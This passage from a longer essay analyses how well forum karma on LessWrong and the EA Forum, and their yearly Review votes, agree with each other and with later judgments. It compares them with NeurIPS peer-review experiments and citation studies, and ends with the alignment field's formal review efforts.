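| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 EA Forum karma |
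|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, scenarios and anything not below | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: jobs, advice and other practical posts | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 81 |
| Choosing between causes, doing the most good | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

On these figures, a post about AI risk with 40 karma on the EA Forum would probably get about 60 on LessWrong. A post about animal welfare would need about 170 on the EA Forum to reach the same score there.

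Kniejski's commentary puts AI risk ahead of productivity, but the table has them the other way round. The difference is small, and with only 20 productivity posts and no standard errors, the order could easily be due to chance. The gap between AI risk and other causes is much larger, but there are only 11 posts on other causes.

The slopes don't show whether LessWrong users like AI posts more or just read more of them, because the analysis has no readership data.

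### Why 59% is not a measure of agreement

Kniejski's model explains 59.4% of the variance in LessWrong karma. At NeurIPS, one committee's average score accounted for about a third of the variation in the other's. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the two forums agree better than the two committees. Kniejski also warns against reading much into the 59.4% figure.

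Variance explained normally measures how much better a model predicts than guessing the average every time. Kniejski's lines have no intercept, so they all pass through zero, and the 59.4% compares them with guessing zero karma for every post, a baseline that almost any line would beat.

Suppose the karma counts on the two sites were unrelated, and that the standard deviation on each site was *c* times the mean. A line through zero would still "explain"

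1 / (1 + *c*²)²

of the variation. That is 64% if *c* is a half and 25% if *c* is 1. In gwern's small LessWrong experiment, *c* was about 0.85, which would give about a third. So much of the 59.4% could arise without any agreement at all.

Fitting a separate line to each topic raises the figure further. Suppose two posts each have 100 karma on the EA Forum, one on AI risk and one on animal welfare. If the model predicts that they will get 151 and 35 on LessWrong, and they do, its predictions are perfect even though the two audiences disagree about whether one post deserves more attention than the other. The NeurIPS correlation was not adjusted for differences in which subjects the committees favoured.

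A few posts with very high karma also strongly affect the lines. An announcement of a YouTube channel by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, got 243 karma on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong, where the line for news posts predicts about 195. Kniejski found that without this post, AI news no longer lagged on LessWrong.

It would be more useful to rank the posts on each site and correlate the ranks, or to count how many posts in one site's top quarter are also in the other's. Both calculations need only the karma counts, which anyone can download.

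### Overlapping readers with different tastes

Even a rank correlation between the two sites wouldn't measure how often LessWrong would reach the same verdicts on a rerun. The two audiences overlap, which makes them agree more than independent groups would. In *Forum + LW relationship*, an EA Forum discussion of the links between the sites, several users say they read both. A crosspost also shows when there are comments on the other site, so readers can follow the conversation there, and someone with an account on each site can vote on both copies. A well-known author's reputation also helps the post on both sites.

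But the audiences want different things. A LessWrong moderator recalls in the same discussion that many early crossposts got little karma there and seemed to make the site worse. Authors now need 100 karma on both sites to use the tool. This rule excludes authors whom one of the audiences doesn't know, and the remaining authors probably crosspost what they expect to suit both. The 189 posts therefore probably show more agreement than a random sample of EA Forum posts would.

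The earlier model of forum voting shows how much a difference in taste could matter. Two runs with the same pool of voters have both quality and shared error in common. If two pools had unrelated shared errors, only quality would link their scores, and the correlation would fall to

1 / (1 + *s* + *h* + *v*/*n*)

For the fifty herding voters in that model, the figure is 0.31, compared with 0.63 when the same pool votes again. LessWrong and the EA Forum could therefore show low agreement even if the verdicts on each were fairly repeatable.

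### Alignment Forum users and other LessWrong voters

LessWrong has also compared specialists with its general users, by counting the same ballots in two ways. *2018 Review*, the site's account of the first LessWrong Review, reports that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts from 2018, 20 of them about AI. Each voter had 500 points to distribute, and doubling the strength of a vote took more than twice as many points.

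The posts about AI that did best among all voters included "Embedded Agents", an illustrated introduction to a research problem, and "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue. When the team counted only Alignment Forum users' votes, "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?" rose above some other alignment posts and reached the top ten overall. The post is about whether the smallest circuit that can do a task might contain a hidden part with goals of its own. Specialists may well value a technical question like this more than general readers do.

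However, one post's rise is weak evidence of such a difference. The median post had votes from only 17 people, and the team estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points would move a post about ten places. Two or three moderately keen voters could produce that change. One voter spent 465 points to give one post, "Realism about Rationality", a score of −30. A count restricted to Alignment Forum users includes fewer voters, so it must be even noisier.

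The overall ranking also includes the Alignment Forum users' votes, which hides some of the difference between them and everyone else. The following year's report, *2019 Review*, has the same problem. It gives one ranking by all 88 voters and another by the 61 who had at least 1,000 karma, so more than two-thirds of the voters in the first ranking are also in the second. Comparing the 61 with the other 27 would avoid this overlap.

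### Links that succeed on a later try

Reddit users repost the same content more often than alignment forum users do, which gives it a second chance. According to Nieman Lab, students in Eric Gilbert's course on online communities at Georgia Tech complained that their links got little attention and then became popular when somebody else posted them. In a 2013 study, Gilbert found that a different user had already posted 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page.

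By coincidence, 52% is also the share of Reddit posts in August 2014 that ended without a single net upvote, which Olson (2015) counted as ignored in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*.

Gilbert's 52% looks very similar to the NeurIPS flip rate, but it depends on how persistent users are. Suppose each post of a link has a one in ten chance of becoming popular. If users repost each failed link once, 47% of the links that succeed will have failed the first time. If they keep reposting until the link succeeds, 90% will have. Reddit's voting is equally noisy in both cases. The 52% also leaves out good links that failed once and that nobody reposted.

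Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, studied 61,110 YouTube videos uploaded and posted to Reddit's main video section in 2012. Users posted 11,297 of them more than once. Stoddard called a video popular if one of its posts scored at least 23, the threshold for the top 10%. Among popular videos, 59% of those with over a million YouTube views became popular on their first submission, compared with 76% of those with fewer views.

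First submissions failed more often for the videos with more views. Stoddard explains that users posted these videos more often, 3.6 times on average compared with 1.5 for all videos, which gave the videos more chances to succeed later. According to its caption, the graph groups videos by their highest-scoring submission. If so, some of the remaining 41% may have done well at first and even better later.

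A repost usually differs from the original in more than its audience. *What's in a name* (Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) tracks 16,736 images that Reddit users submitted a total of 132,307 times. Images tended to do worse with each new submission, especially if the previous one was recent or had done well in a large community. The time of day and the choice of community also mattered. Users posted a picture of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln 25 times. It first succeeded on the fifth attempt and first had a big success on the tenth. Four of the submissions used some version of the title "'Merica!", and only one of those succeeded.

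To test titles directly, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave each of 85 images two titles, one that their model rated highly and one that it rated poorly. They posted both versions at about the same time in two different communities. After a day, the posts with the higher-rated titles had a total score of 10,959, and the others had 3,438. A few hits may account for much of this gap, since two of the posts with higher-rated titles reached Reddit's front page, and differences between the communities may account for some of it. But if a title can make a difference even close to that size, a repost with a new title is a poor test of noise. Gilbert found that most reposts had new titles, though most of the words were usually the same.

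### The luck of a first placement

Stoddard also held early votes constant on Hacker News, whose ranking formula LessWrong borrowed. An article there joins the main ranking once its score passes a threshold. Stoddard took articles that joined with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Whether each started on the first page or a later one depended mostly on which other articles were in the ranking at that moment.

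Hacker News articles that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second and 4 for those on the third. Some of the gap could reflect differences in quality between the articles, but their records were nearly identical when they entered. This herding error comes from visibility, since few users look at the second page.

Stoddard nevertheless thinks popular articles mostly deserve their popularity. Stoddard used the votes each article received at each position on the page to estimate how many it would have received if everyone had seen all articles equally often and without their scores. The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five sections of Reddit. The same method, applied to the music markets with visible download counts, predicted very well how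 successful the songs were relative to each other in the market without counts.

These correlations probably overstate repeatability, because any luck in an article's votes raises both its score and its estimated quality. They also leave out articles that disappeared at once. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the two-week study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard says some of the rest were probably good.

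### A duplicate experiment for a forum

A proper test would give every post two karma counts and assign each reader at random to one of them. Readers would see only the count they were assigned to, and their votes would change only that count. The site would also have to rank the front page for each reader by the counts that reader sees. With a common front page, both groups would miss the same unlucky posts, and this would look like agreement.

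The forum could split its users once for the whole test, as NeurIPS split its reviewers in 2014, or make a new split for every post, much as NeurIPS did in 2021. A new split for every post would be better, because a single split might put most of the heavy voters who like a particular subject in one group.

The organisers would need to fix the selection rule before seeing any results. They might count a post as selected if it is in the top quarter of that month's alignment posts after 30 days, since a quarter is close to the acceptance rate at NeurIPS. If they chose the threshold afterwards, they could make the forum look better or worse, because the top 3% will nearly always have a higher flip rate than the top 25%. They would also need to define "alignment post" in advance.

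Comments are harder to separate. If both groups share one comment section, a good criticism will reach everyone and bring the two counts closer together. Someone may also mention a post's karma, which would confuse readers who see a different count. Splitting the comments would prevent both problems but halve every discussion, and few users would accept that for months. With shared comments, the test would probably overstate repeatability somewhat.

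Splitting the voters has the opposite effect. A forum can't double its readers as NeurIPS doubled its reviewers, so each count would have only half the usual votes. In the earlier example of fifty voters without herding, two groups of 25 would have a correlation of 0.83, whereas two groups of fifty would have 0.91. A standard correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two halves, recovers the 0.91. With herding, the formula overcorrects. The groups of 25 would correlate at 0.59, which the formula raises to 0.74, but the correct value is 0.63. The organisers should therefore report both figures and treat the corrected one as an upper limit.

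### How many posts the test would need

If about half of the selected posts would change on a rerun, the standard error of the flip rate from a list of *m* posts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *m*)

In 2014 each NeurIPS committee accepted about 43 papers, which gives a standard error of 8 percentage points. A list of 100 posts would reduce it to 5 points. Every duplicate experiment produces two lists, and pooling them lowers the standard errors to about 6.5 and 4.3 points. The forum would need 400 posts in total for its top quarter to contain 100.

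That would be enough to tell whether a forum is much noisier than a conference. The 2021 flip rate at NeurIPS has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would require more than 500 selected posts, or over 2,000 in total. The real precision would be a little worse, since posts that appear in the same week compete for the same readers.

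Kniejski's sample of 189 crossposts covered just under seven months and included 134 on AI safety. At that rate, collecting 400 AI safety crossposts would take about 20 months. But crossposts are only part of what LessWrong publishes on AI, so a test that included all of its alignment posts would finish sooner.

### What it would cost

Unlike a second conference committee, the test would require no extra reading, because forum users vote anyway. The main drawbacks would be the programming work and a worse front page. LessWrong already stores two scores for every Alignment Forum post, but it would have to show each reader only one and rank posts by that score. The programming might be too much for the EA Forum's very small technical team.

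The front page would get worse because each ranking would use only half the votes, so chance would have more influence on what people read, and some authors would lose readers. To compensate them, a forum could follow NeurIPS's example and, at the end of each month, promote every post in the top quarter of either count.

A forum's staff could get a partial answer with little effort by randomly splitting a post's existing votes in half and comparing the halves. But the voters all saw the same total and the same front page, so any herding would look like agreement. The result would be too favourable, as it is with estimates from ordinary conference reviews.

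The LessWrong Review suits this method better because its voters don't see a running total while voting, though they have seen the posts' karma. LessWrong published plots of the individual votes for both 2018 and 2019, so an outsider could divide them. The top quarter of the 116 posts in the 2019 vote is 29 posts, enough to estimate the flip rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

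## Does either filter pick what is later valued?

Running a filter twice shows how repeatable it is, but not whether it picks good work. To judge that, we need later evidence of which papers and posts turned out well. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, and LessWrong and the EA Forum have asked users to vote again on old posts.

### Citations seven years later

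In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions on Semantic Scholar. They had citation counts for all 414 accepted papers. For the 1,264 rejected ones, they searched for a similar title with the same contact author, and found 680. Of these, 427 had been published, including 15 at NeurIPS in a later year and 72 at AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. The other 253 were online but had no publication venue.

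A few papers collect a large share of all citations, so Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of one plus the citation count. On this scale, going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. They compared the result with three scores that reviewers had given in 2014:

| Reviewers' average score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 0.049 |
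| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 0.038 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| Confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Of the reviewers' scores, the quality score mattered most for acceptance. It had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers. Rejected papers with higher quality scores tended to get more citations later, though the relation was weak. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

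Reviewers also mistakenly rejected several papers that later collected hundreds or thousands of citations. One of them now has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### Why accepted papers alone give a low correlation

Part of the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves little variation in score to predict anything with. A paper that scored 7.2 may well be no better than one that scored 6.8, even if papers that scored 8 are usually much better than papers that scored 3.

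Suppose that scores and log citations follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ* across all submissions. If a group's scores vary only *k* times as much as everyone's, the correlation within that group is

*ρk* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*k*²)

If NeurIPS accepts the quarter of papers with the highest scores, *k* is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies a *ρ* of about 0.29, which predicts a correlation of 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation is 0.05, which is lower by a little under two standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in both correlations. So the narrower range of scores among accepted papers explains about two-fifths of the difference between the two correlations, and chance could just about explain the rest.

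A perfect correlation was never possible. By the same formula, a second NeurIPS committee's scores, which correlate with the first committee's at 0.55 overall, would correlate at only 0.31 among the papers that the first accepted. The 0.05 is still low compared with 0.31.

Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find 584 of the rejected papers, which adds some uncertainty. Some probably changed their titles, and others may never have been published. If the missing papers mostly had low scores and few citations, the correlation of 0.22 is too low, and there is more reason to think that reviewers struggle more with strong papers. The duplicate experiments also support that conclusion, since committees at both NeurIPS and ESA agreed poorly about which papers were the best.

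The correlation between scores and citations looks strong when we group accepted and rejected papers together, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Cortes and Lawrence warn that acceptance itself probably brought citations, because accepted papers came out earlier and had the attention of everyone at the conference. A good score could therefore lead to more citations even if the reviewers had chosen at random.

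### What citations miss

Citations are a rough measure of merit. They leave out a paper's use in industry or public policy, for example, and a sound paper on an unpopular subject won't get many.

NeurIPS didn't ask its reviewers to predict citations with the quality score either. It asked about potential impact separately, and its instructions mentioned technically strong papers that were unlikely to lead to much further research. A reviewer following these instructions would have scored such a paper high for quality and low for impact. The impact score did predict citations better than the quality score did.

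The best predictor was reviewers' confidence. Cortes and Lawrence again point to clear writing, which probably brings a paper more citations too. The same correlation would also appear if popular subjects had more experts, who review confidently and later cite each other's work.

### How the LessWrong Review works

LessWrong describes its yearly Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It starts in December and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so every post is between one and two years old. The delay is meant to let the excitement fade and give any flaws time to show.

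*Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the Review of 2024's posts, describes three stages. For the first two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs at least two positive votes to continue. Users then spend a month writing public comments, called reviews, on how the posts have held up. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, and the voting page makes voters at least skim the reviews first.

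Voters can rate a post as good (1), important (4) or extremely important (9), or give it the negative of any of these scores. According to *Are we full of bullshit?*, these votes use 1, 10 and 45 of a voter's 500 points, so one person could rate up to 11 posts extremely important, or up to 50 important. If a voter goes over 500 points, LessWrong scales all their votes down.

LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. They nominated 671, and 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The top 50, about 1% of the year's posts, went into the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 of the voters voted on six or more posts. Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top 50.

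The first Review, for posts from 2018, had 59 voters, and only users with at least 1,000 karma could take part. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 211 voters for the 2020 posts and 238 for the 2021 posts.

Which post ranks first can depend on who votes. In *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, the clear winner among all users was microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities. Users with at least 1,000 karma and Alignment Forum users both gave first place to "Draft Report on AI Timelines", a forecast of when AI might transform the world. The high-karma users otherwise chose nearly the same top ten as all users.

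### Karma against the Review vote

LessWrong users compared the votes in the *2018 Review* with the karma of the same posts. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author. With each post's rank instead of its vote total, the correlation was 0.46.

With only 75 posts, these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.355 runs from 0.14 to 0.54.

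The relation seemed fairly steady up to about 150 karma and weaker above that. One user took this as weak evidence of herding, because very popular posts might attract votes just for being popular. Another pointed out that every vote counted at the voter's full strength until June 2018, when LessWrong introduced the choice between normal and strong votes. The pattern could also be due to chance, since few posts had more than 150 karma and the users were judging a scatterplot by eye.

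There is much less evidence for later years. In the *2019 Review*, the LessWrong team says it saw "little correlation" between karma and votes in both 2018 and 2019, but gives no coefficient. LessWrong doesn't seem to have published one for any Review since.

The team regards the low correlation as a good sign, because a Review that merely reproduced the karma ranking would be a waste of effort. That's true, but random votes wouldn't correlate with karma either. The first Review was noisy, with votes from only 17 people on the median post. Nobody knows how repeatable either vote is, but if a rerun of each would correlate at 0.7 with the original, the measured correlation of 0.425 would mean a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying opinions.

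### Popular posts that nobody nominates

These correlations cover only posts that reached the vote, so they leave out many that were popular for a week and then forgotten. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* gives an idea of how common those are. When a post reaches 100 karma, a LessWrong bot opens a market on Manifold Markets, a play-money betting site, on whether the post will make the top 50. The bot sets the starting chance at 14%, because 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma and there are 50 places. The true average chance is lower if any post with less than 100 karma gets in.

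The article's author made a hobby of betting against posts that obviously would not win, including a fundraising appeal, a link to an obituary of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, an April Fools' joke, and a research team's list of 45 project ideas in interpretability. Readers had good reasons to upvote them all. The list of projects may even have been more useful to alignment researchers than many of the winners, but only for a while.

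If an outsider can tell from the title that a post won't last, its high karma isn't noise, and a rerun of the vote would probably give it a high score again. Conferences such as NeurIPS rarely face this problem because people don't submit obituaries or other pieces of passing interest to them.

The Review is also a poor way to find popular posts that were wrong. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* proposes an "anti-review" to look for well-loved posts that turned out to be false or badly confused. Someone replies that comparing the most upvoted posts with the Review results already gives such a list. But a post can also be missing from the results because it was only of passing interest or because nobody remembered to nominate it.

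The rules discourage criticism of unreviewed posts. A post needs one review to enter the final vote, and a negative review counts, so someone who thinks an unreviewed post is bad can hurt its chances more by not reviewing it.

### Links from later posts

Links from later posts are LessWrong's closest equivalent to citations. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* lists the top 100 posts from 2022, ranked by the total karma of the posts that link to them. The LessWrong team thought such a list might help voters in the Review find good posts that had been overlooked.

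The first 20 posts on the list have a median karma of about 256, and the last 20 about 99, so karma and later links are correlated even among the most linked posts. However, a post with high karma gets more readers, some of whom will link to it, just as acceptance at NeurIPS probably brings citations.

Some posts are large exceptions, in both directions. "It's Probably Not Lithium", a post about the causes of obesity, had 441 karma but only 5 links. An instalment of a series on AI modelled on the brain had 57 karma and 30 links. Voters may have underrated it, but authors can also raise their own link counts, as researchers can by citing their own papers. Instalments of a series tend to link to each other, and eight others from this series are in the top 100.

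### The EA Forum's Decade Review

The EA Forum held a similar vote on its posts published from 2011 to 2020. Users nominated 592 posts, and each needed a review to reach the final round. *Decade review update posts need 1 review to advance* explains that the organisers wanted voters to reconsider posts "rather than just riding on their original karma".

In *Improving Karma* (2022), Nathan Young theorised that karma favours posts that the typical reader can understand and check over specialised work and criticism that is hard to verify. To test this, Young compared the top 150 posts in the Decade Review with the top 371 posts by karma, which the forum had adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, which Young calls a passing grade.

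The 0.47 correlation is shaky because more than half of the 150 posts weren't among the 371 with known karma ranks. Young gave each of the others a rank of 1,000, so a post that was really 380th counts the same as one that was really 3,000th, and both are far behind the post in 371st place. The correlation therefore depends heavily on whether posts made the karma list at all, and a different substitute for the missing ranks would have changed it.

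Young also started from the winners of the Decade Review, so the comparison omits posts that had high karma but later did badly in the vote. Including them would probably lower the agreement. But leaving out everything below 150th place also narrows the range, which usually lowers a correlation. We can't tell which effect is larger.

The missing posts are more informative than the 0.47. Someone who had read the 371 posts with the most karma would have missed more than half of the 150 that voters later considered the best. The dates the lists covered may explain some of this. If the 371 included posts from 2021 and 2022, these were too recent for the Decade Review and took up places that older posts could have had.

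### Small tests against expert estimates

Two other comparisons use estimates instead of votes. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, assessed the first ten winners of the EA Forum Prize and estimated the value of eight of them in "quality-adjusted research papers". *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compares these estimates with the posts' karma and finds a correlation of about 0.46 (*p* ≈ 0.25). Another version of the analysis gives 0.4.

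Eight posts are far too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If it is 0.4, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. All eight had won a prize, so the sample includes no ordinary or bad posts. The 0.46 is also hard to interpret because it comes from a fitted line forced through zero. The result for crossposts on LessWrong and the EA Forum has the same problem.

The test does suggest that karma can't rise in proportion to large differences in value. On Sempere's scale, a particularly valuable paper is worth a thousand good blog posts. At the fitted line's rate, the blog post would need 1 karma, the paper about 1,050, and a research agenda at least 10,500. No forum has enough voters to produce such totals, so karma could at best rank posts correctly.

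The other comparison comes from an essay contest. A commenter on *Forum ranking system prototype cause prioritsation contest* noticed that the three entries with the most karma also had the highest odds of winning on a prediction market. Bettors could see the karma and probably took it into account.

### Forum and conference side by side

We can compare these correlations with the NeurIPS experiments by converting them with the earlier formula, as if each measure selected the top quarter of the work. "Kept" is the share of the first measure's top quarter that is also in the second's, which would be 25% if the selection were random.

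| First measure | Second measure | Correlation | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NeurIPS committee's scores, 2014 | Another committee's scores | 0.55 | 51% |
| EA Forum karma | Decade Review ranking | 0.47 | 47% |
| LessWrong karma, one post left out | 2018 Review vote | 0.425 | 44% |
| LessWrong karma | 2018 Review vote | 0.355 | 41% |
| NeurIPS scores, 2014 (estimate for all submissions) | Citations by 2021 | 0.29 | 38% |

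Karma keeps 41% to 47%, compared with about half for the NeurIPS committees. This difference doesn't show that forum voting is slightly noisier than conference review, because the two NeurIPS committees answered the same question at the same time, while karma and Review voters did not. Karma voters say what they want to see more of that week, and Review voters say what still seems important a year or two later, so they may both be right when they disagree.

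Including only nominated posts also makes karma look worse. Posts usually need some attention to be nominated, so the vote includes few posts with very low karma. In 2018, 75 of about 1,500 posts reached the vote. If these had been exactly the 75 with the most karma, a correlation of 0.355 among them would correspond to about 0.71 across all the year's posts. This assumption is extreme, because users chose posts for their importance and passed over many with high karma, but it shows how much the selection could matter.

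Other features of the Review make karma look like a better filter. Many Review voters had already given the posts karma, and all of them could see the totals. According to a comment on *2020 review final voting*, the 2020 ballot could put the posts a voter had previously voted on at the top. People also tend to vote on posts they have read, and high-karma posts have had more readers. The EA Forum let users sort posts by karma when nominating them.

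In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon (2024) recalls that the first Review hid authors' names and put posts in random order, but that later ones mostly stopped doing this to help voters work efficiently. For the 2024 posts, *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* published the top 50 from the nomination stage before the final vote. LessWrong also weighted each person's Review votes by the strength of their strong vote, so the users with the most influence over karma also had the most influence over the Review.

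Comparing the forums with the last row of the table is a little fairer, because both measure an early judgment against a later one. Karma does better, at 41% to 47% against 38%, but the forum had an easier test. Its review voters come from the same community as the karma voters and share many of its opinions. The researchers deciding what to cite were a much wider group than the NeurIPS reviewers and had never seen the reviewers' scores, although they could see which papers NeurIPS had accepted.

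A fair test would need judges from neither group. Specialists could rate a random sample of alignment posts and papers from the same year without seeing the score, author or venue. The sample would include posts that got little karma and papers that a conference rejected. The specialists would recognise the famous work, but little of the rest.

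## Errors that a whole pool of judges shares

A rerun can't reveal mistakes that a whole pool of judges shares, and nobody has yet had outside specialists judge a random sample of posts and papers. The evidence on shared errors therefore comes from individual cases and from accounts by people who run the forums, write for them or review for conferences.

### Posts that everyone can judge

All ten of the EA Forum's highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, although such posts drew less than a third of the year's karma. The year was unusual because FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, collapsed that November. But the forum's team thought the pattern had a more general cause.

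The team thinks readers have different interests, such as forecasting or animal welfare, and the community is the one subject they all share. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people feel able to judge usually gets more karma. The team imagined an author who writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a few appreciative comments, then writes a quick post about the forum's font and gets far more karma. After a few such experiences, the author may start to believe that the community cares more about fonts.

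A second audience from the same forum would have the same overlapping interests and would probably put the same kind of post on top.

Some users replied that there was no error to correct. One argued that high karma is a reliable sign that general readers will find a post interesting and understandable. On this view, many good posts never get high karma, but few bad ones do. Another pointed out that 80,000 Hours ranked building effective altruism third on its list of pressing problems, so posts that improve the community may deserve their votes. A member of the forum's team answered that karma doesn't have to track a post's impact, since its main purpose is to order the front page.

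I think the users are right about karma as a guide to casual reading. But the team also noticed that people who want to assess the forum's quality often go straight to its list of top posts, and the list misleads them. Someone looking for the best alignment research has the same problem, because few readers can judge a difficult technical post.

One commenter suggested ranking each post mainly against others with the same topic tags. This would reduce the advantage of popular topics, but easy posts would still have an advantage over hard ones on the same topic.

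*Improving on the Karma System* proposes a more thorough change, in which users rate posts from half a star to five stars. Moderators would carefully rate a small sample of posts, and users whose ratings came close to theirs would gain influence. Voters would then have a reason to think about quality, but they would also learn to copy any mistakes in the moderators' judgment.

### A post marked down for its author

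In the first LessWrong Review, an essay called "Affordance Widths" finished with a score of about −140. It is the post LessWrong users left out when they recalculated the correlation between karma and the Review vote. A LessWrong staff member thought the score had little to do with the essay's merits, and that voters mainly didn't want its author represented in a book of the site's best writing. The staff member considered the essay basically true, though not good enough for the book, and doubted that anyone judging it without knowing the author would have scored it so low.

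At least five people must have voted against the essay, because under the Review's voting rules, someone who used nearly all of their 500 points on one post could lower its total by 31. Probably more people voted against it, but less strongly. The staff member expected any other post by a similarly unpopular author to do about as badly, even if its ideas were important. The essay had been public for more than a year, so many voters presumably knew who wrote it, and repeating the vote would not have helped.

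The −140 may have been an accurate answer to "Do we want this author in our book?", but it was probably far too low as a verdict on the essay. The staff member suggested asking voters separately about truth, usefulness and reputation, but worried that they would not keep these apart if the results still decided who got the prestige.

"Affordance Widths" is easy to notice because its score was so extreme. If voters gave a well-liked author's post an extra 10 or 15 points, the post could rise about ten places and would look just like a good post doing well.

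### Who checks the details

The Alignment Forum's founders preferred a forum to a journal because they expected "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in Pablo's 2022 EA Forum wiki entry). The forum is fast, but many posts get little scrutiny. When Shimi (2021) asked for posts that deserved a thorough review in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, several authors named their own neglected work. Charlie Steiner had never received any feedback on one post. Gordon Seidoh Worley couldn't tell whether readers had ignored his because they disagreed with it or because they found it obvious. Another author had co-written a post on why quantum computing would not help with alignment, but readers kept asking him why he thought it would.

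Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about when transformative AI might arrive, suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma, because mistakes in them matter more. He also nominated his own rebuttal of an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. He said many people cited their argument with approval. If he was right, much of the field had made the same mistake, and neither karma nor citations would have revealed it.

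Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret ran the project unofficially, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, they examined a post in which Kokotajlo describes five ways to build transformative AI with a trillion times more computing power. They found the scenarios worrying but too thinly explained. Their main criticism was that the post mattered only if so much computing power could arrive soon, which Kokotajlo had never tried to show.

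Kokotajlo replied under the review that he had neither assumed this nor believed it. The trillionfold increase was a thought experiment. He argued that if it would very probably be enough, then a much smaller, achievable increase must also have a better chance than people thought. Shimi admitted to having misread a key sentence, but still saw no reason to draw conclusions about smaller increases from the scenarios.

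Collman supported this with an example about two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if only the second does, and 3 if neither does, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 becomes impossible. The chance of scoring 2 rises to 50%, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%. In the same way, evidence that a huge amount of computing power would be enough doesn't necessarily make a small amount more likely to be enough. Kokotajlo thought this made a fair amount of sense, though he still gave smaller increases a good chance of being enough.

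All three reviewers had approved the mistaken criticism, so a count of their votes would have made it look well supported. But they had worked on it together, and a second panel might not have made the same mistake. The author's reply exposed the error. Even so, when LessWrong later highlighted the review, the staff member responsible left out the correction because they had not read enough of the exchange, which they acknowledged after Kokotajlo objected.

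The project also reviewed a research agenda called "Learning Normativity" in June 2021. When LessWrong users later discussed a wider review process for alignment work, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was not optimistic. He found much of the field's writing conceptually confused or poorly argued, and thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about which research is worth doing, because commenters on the two forums rarely engaged well with a post's details and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper.

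Collman answered that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. Rohin Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. They differ over how much of the error reviewers and authors share. If a field's reviewers have the same blind spots as its authors, adding more reviewers won't help, however careful they are.

Rohin Shah wrote detailed comments, but he gave most of his feedback on papers privately. He estimated that making it public might take ten times the work, since he would have to explain himself to strangers and would hold himself to a higher standard. A post with no technical criticism under it may therefore still have been checked. Some forum users do write thorough public reviews. One spent about eight hours reviewing a paper about linear probes, which are tools for reading information out of a neural network, whereas Arbuzov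 and colleagues allow two hours for a NeurIPS review.

### Formal review for alignment papers

The next serious attempt came from ILIAD, an alignment conference with about 120 participants that first met in Berkeley in 2024. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers published nine papers after a review process that took more than eight months. They randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard, but they were satisfied with the quality of the papers.

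The organisers of the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. *An alignment journal features and policies* puts the total at about $850 per paper and reprints three of the abstracts.

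The abstracts contain the kind of detail that Rohin Shah found lacking on the forums. One reviewer called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but still useful. Another warned that Abram Demski's decision theory theorems relied on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other. A third noted that Aryeh Brill's model of how general abilities emerge in larger AI systems didn't explain why so many general-purpose circuits appeared at once.

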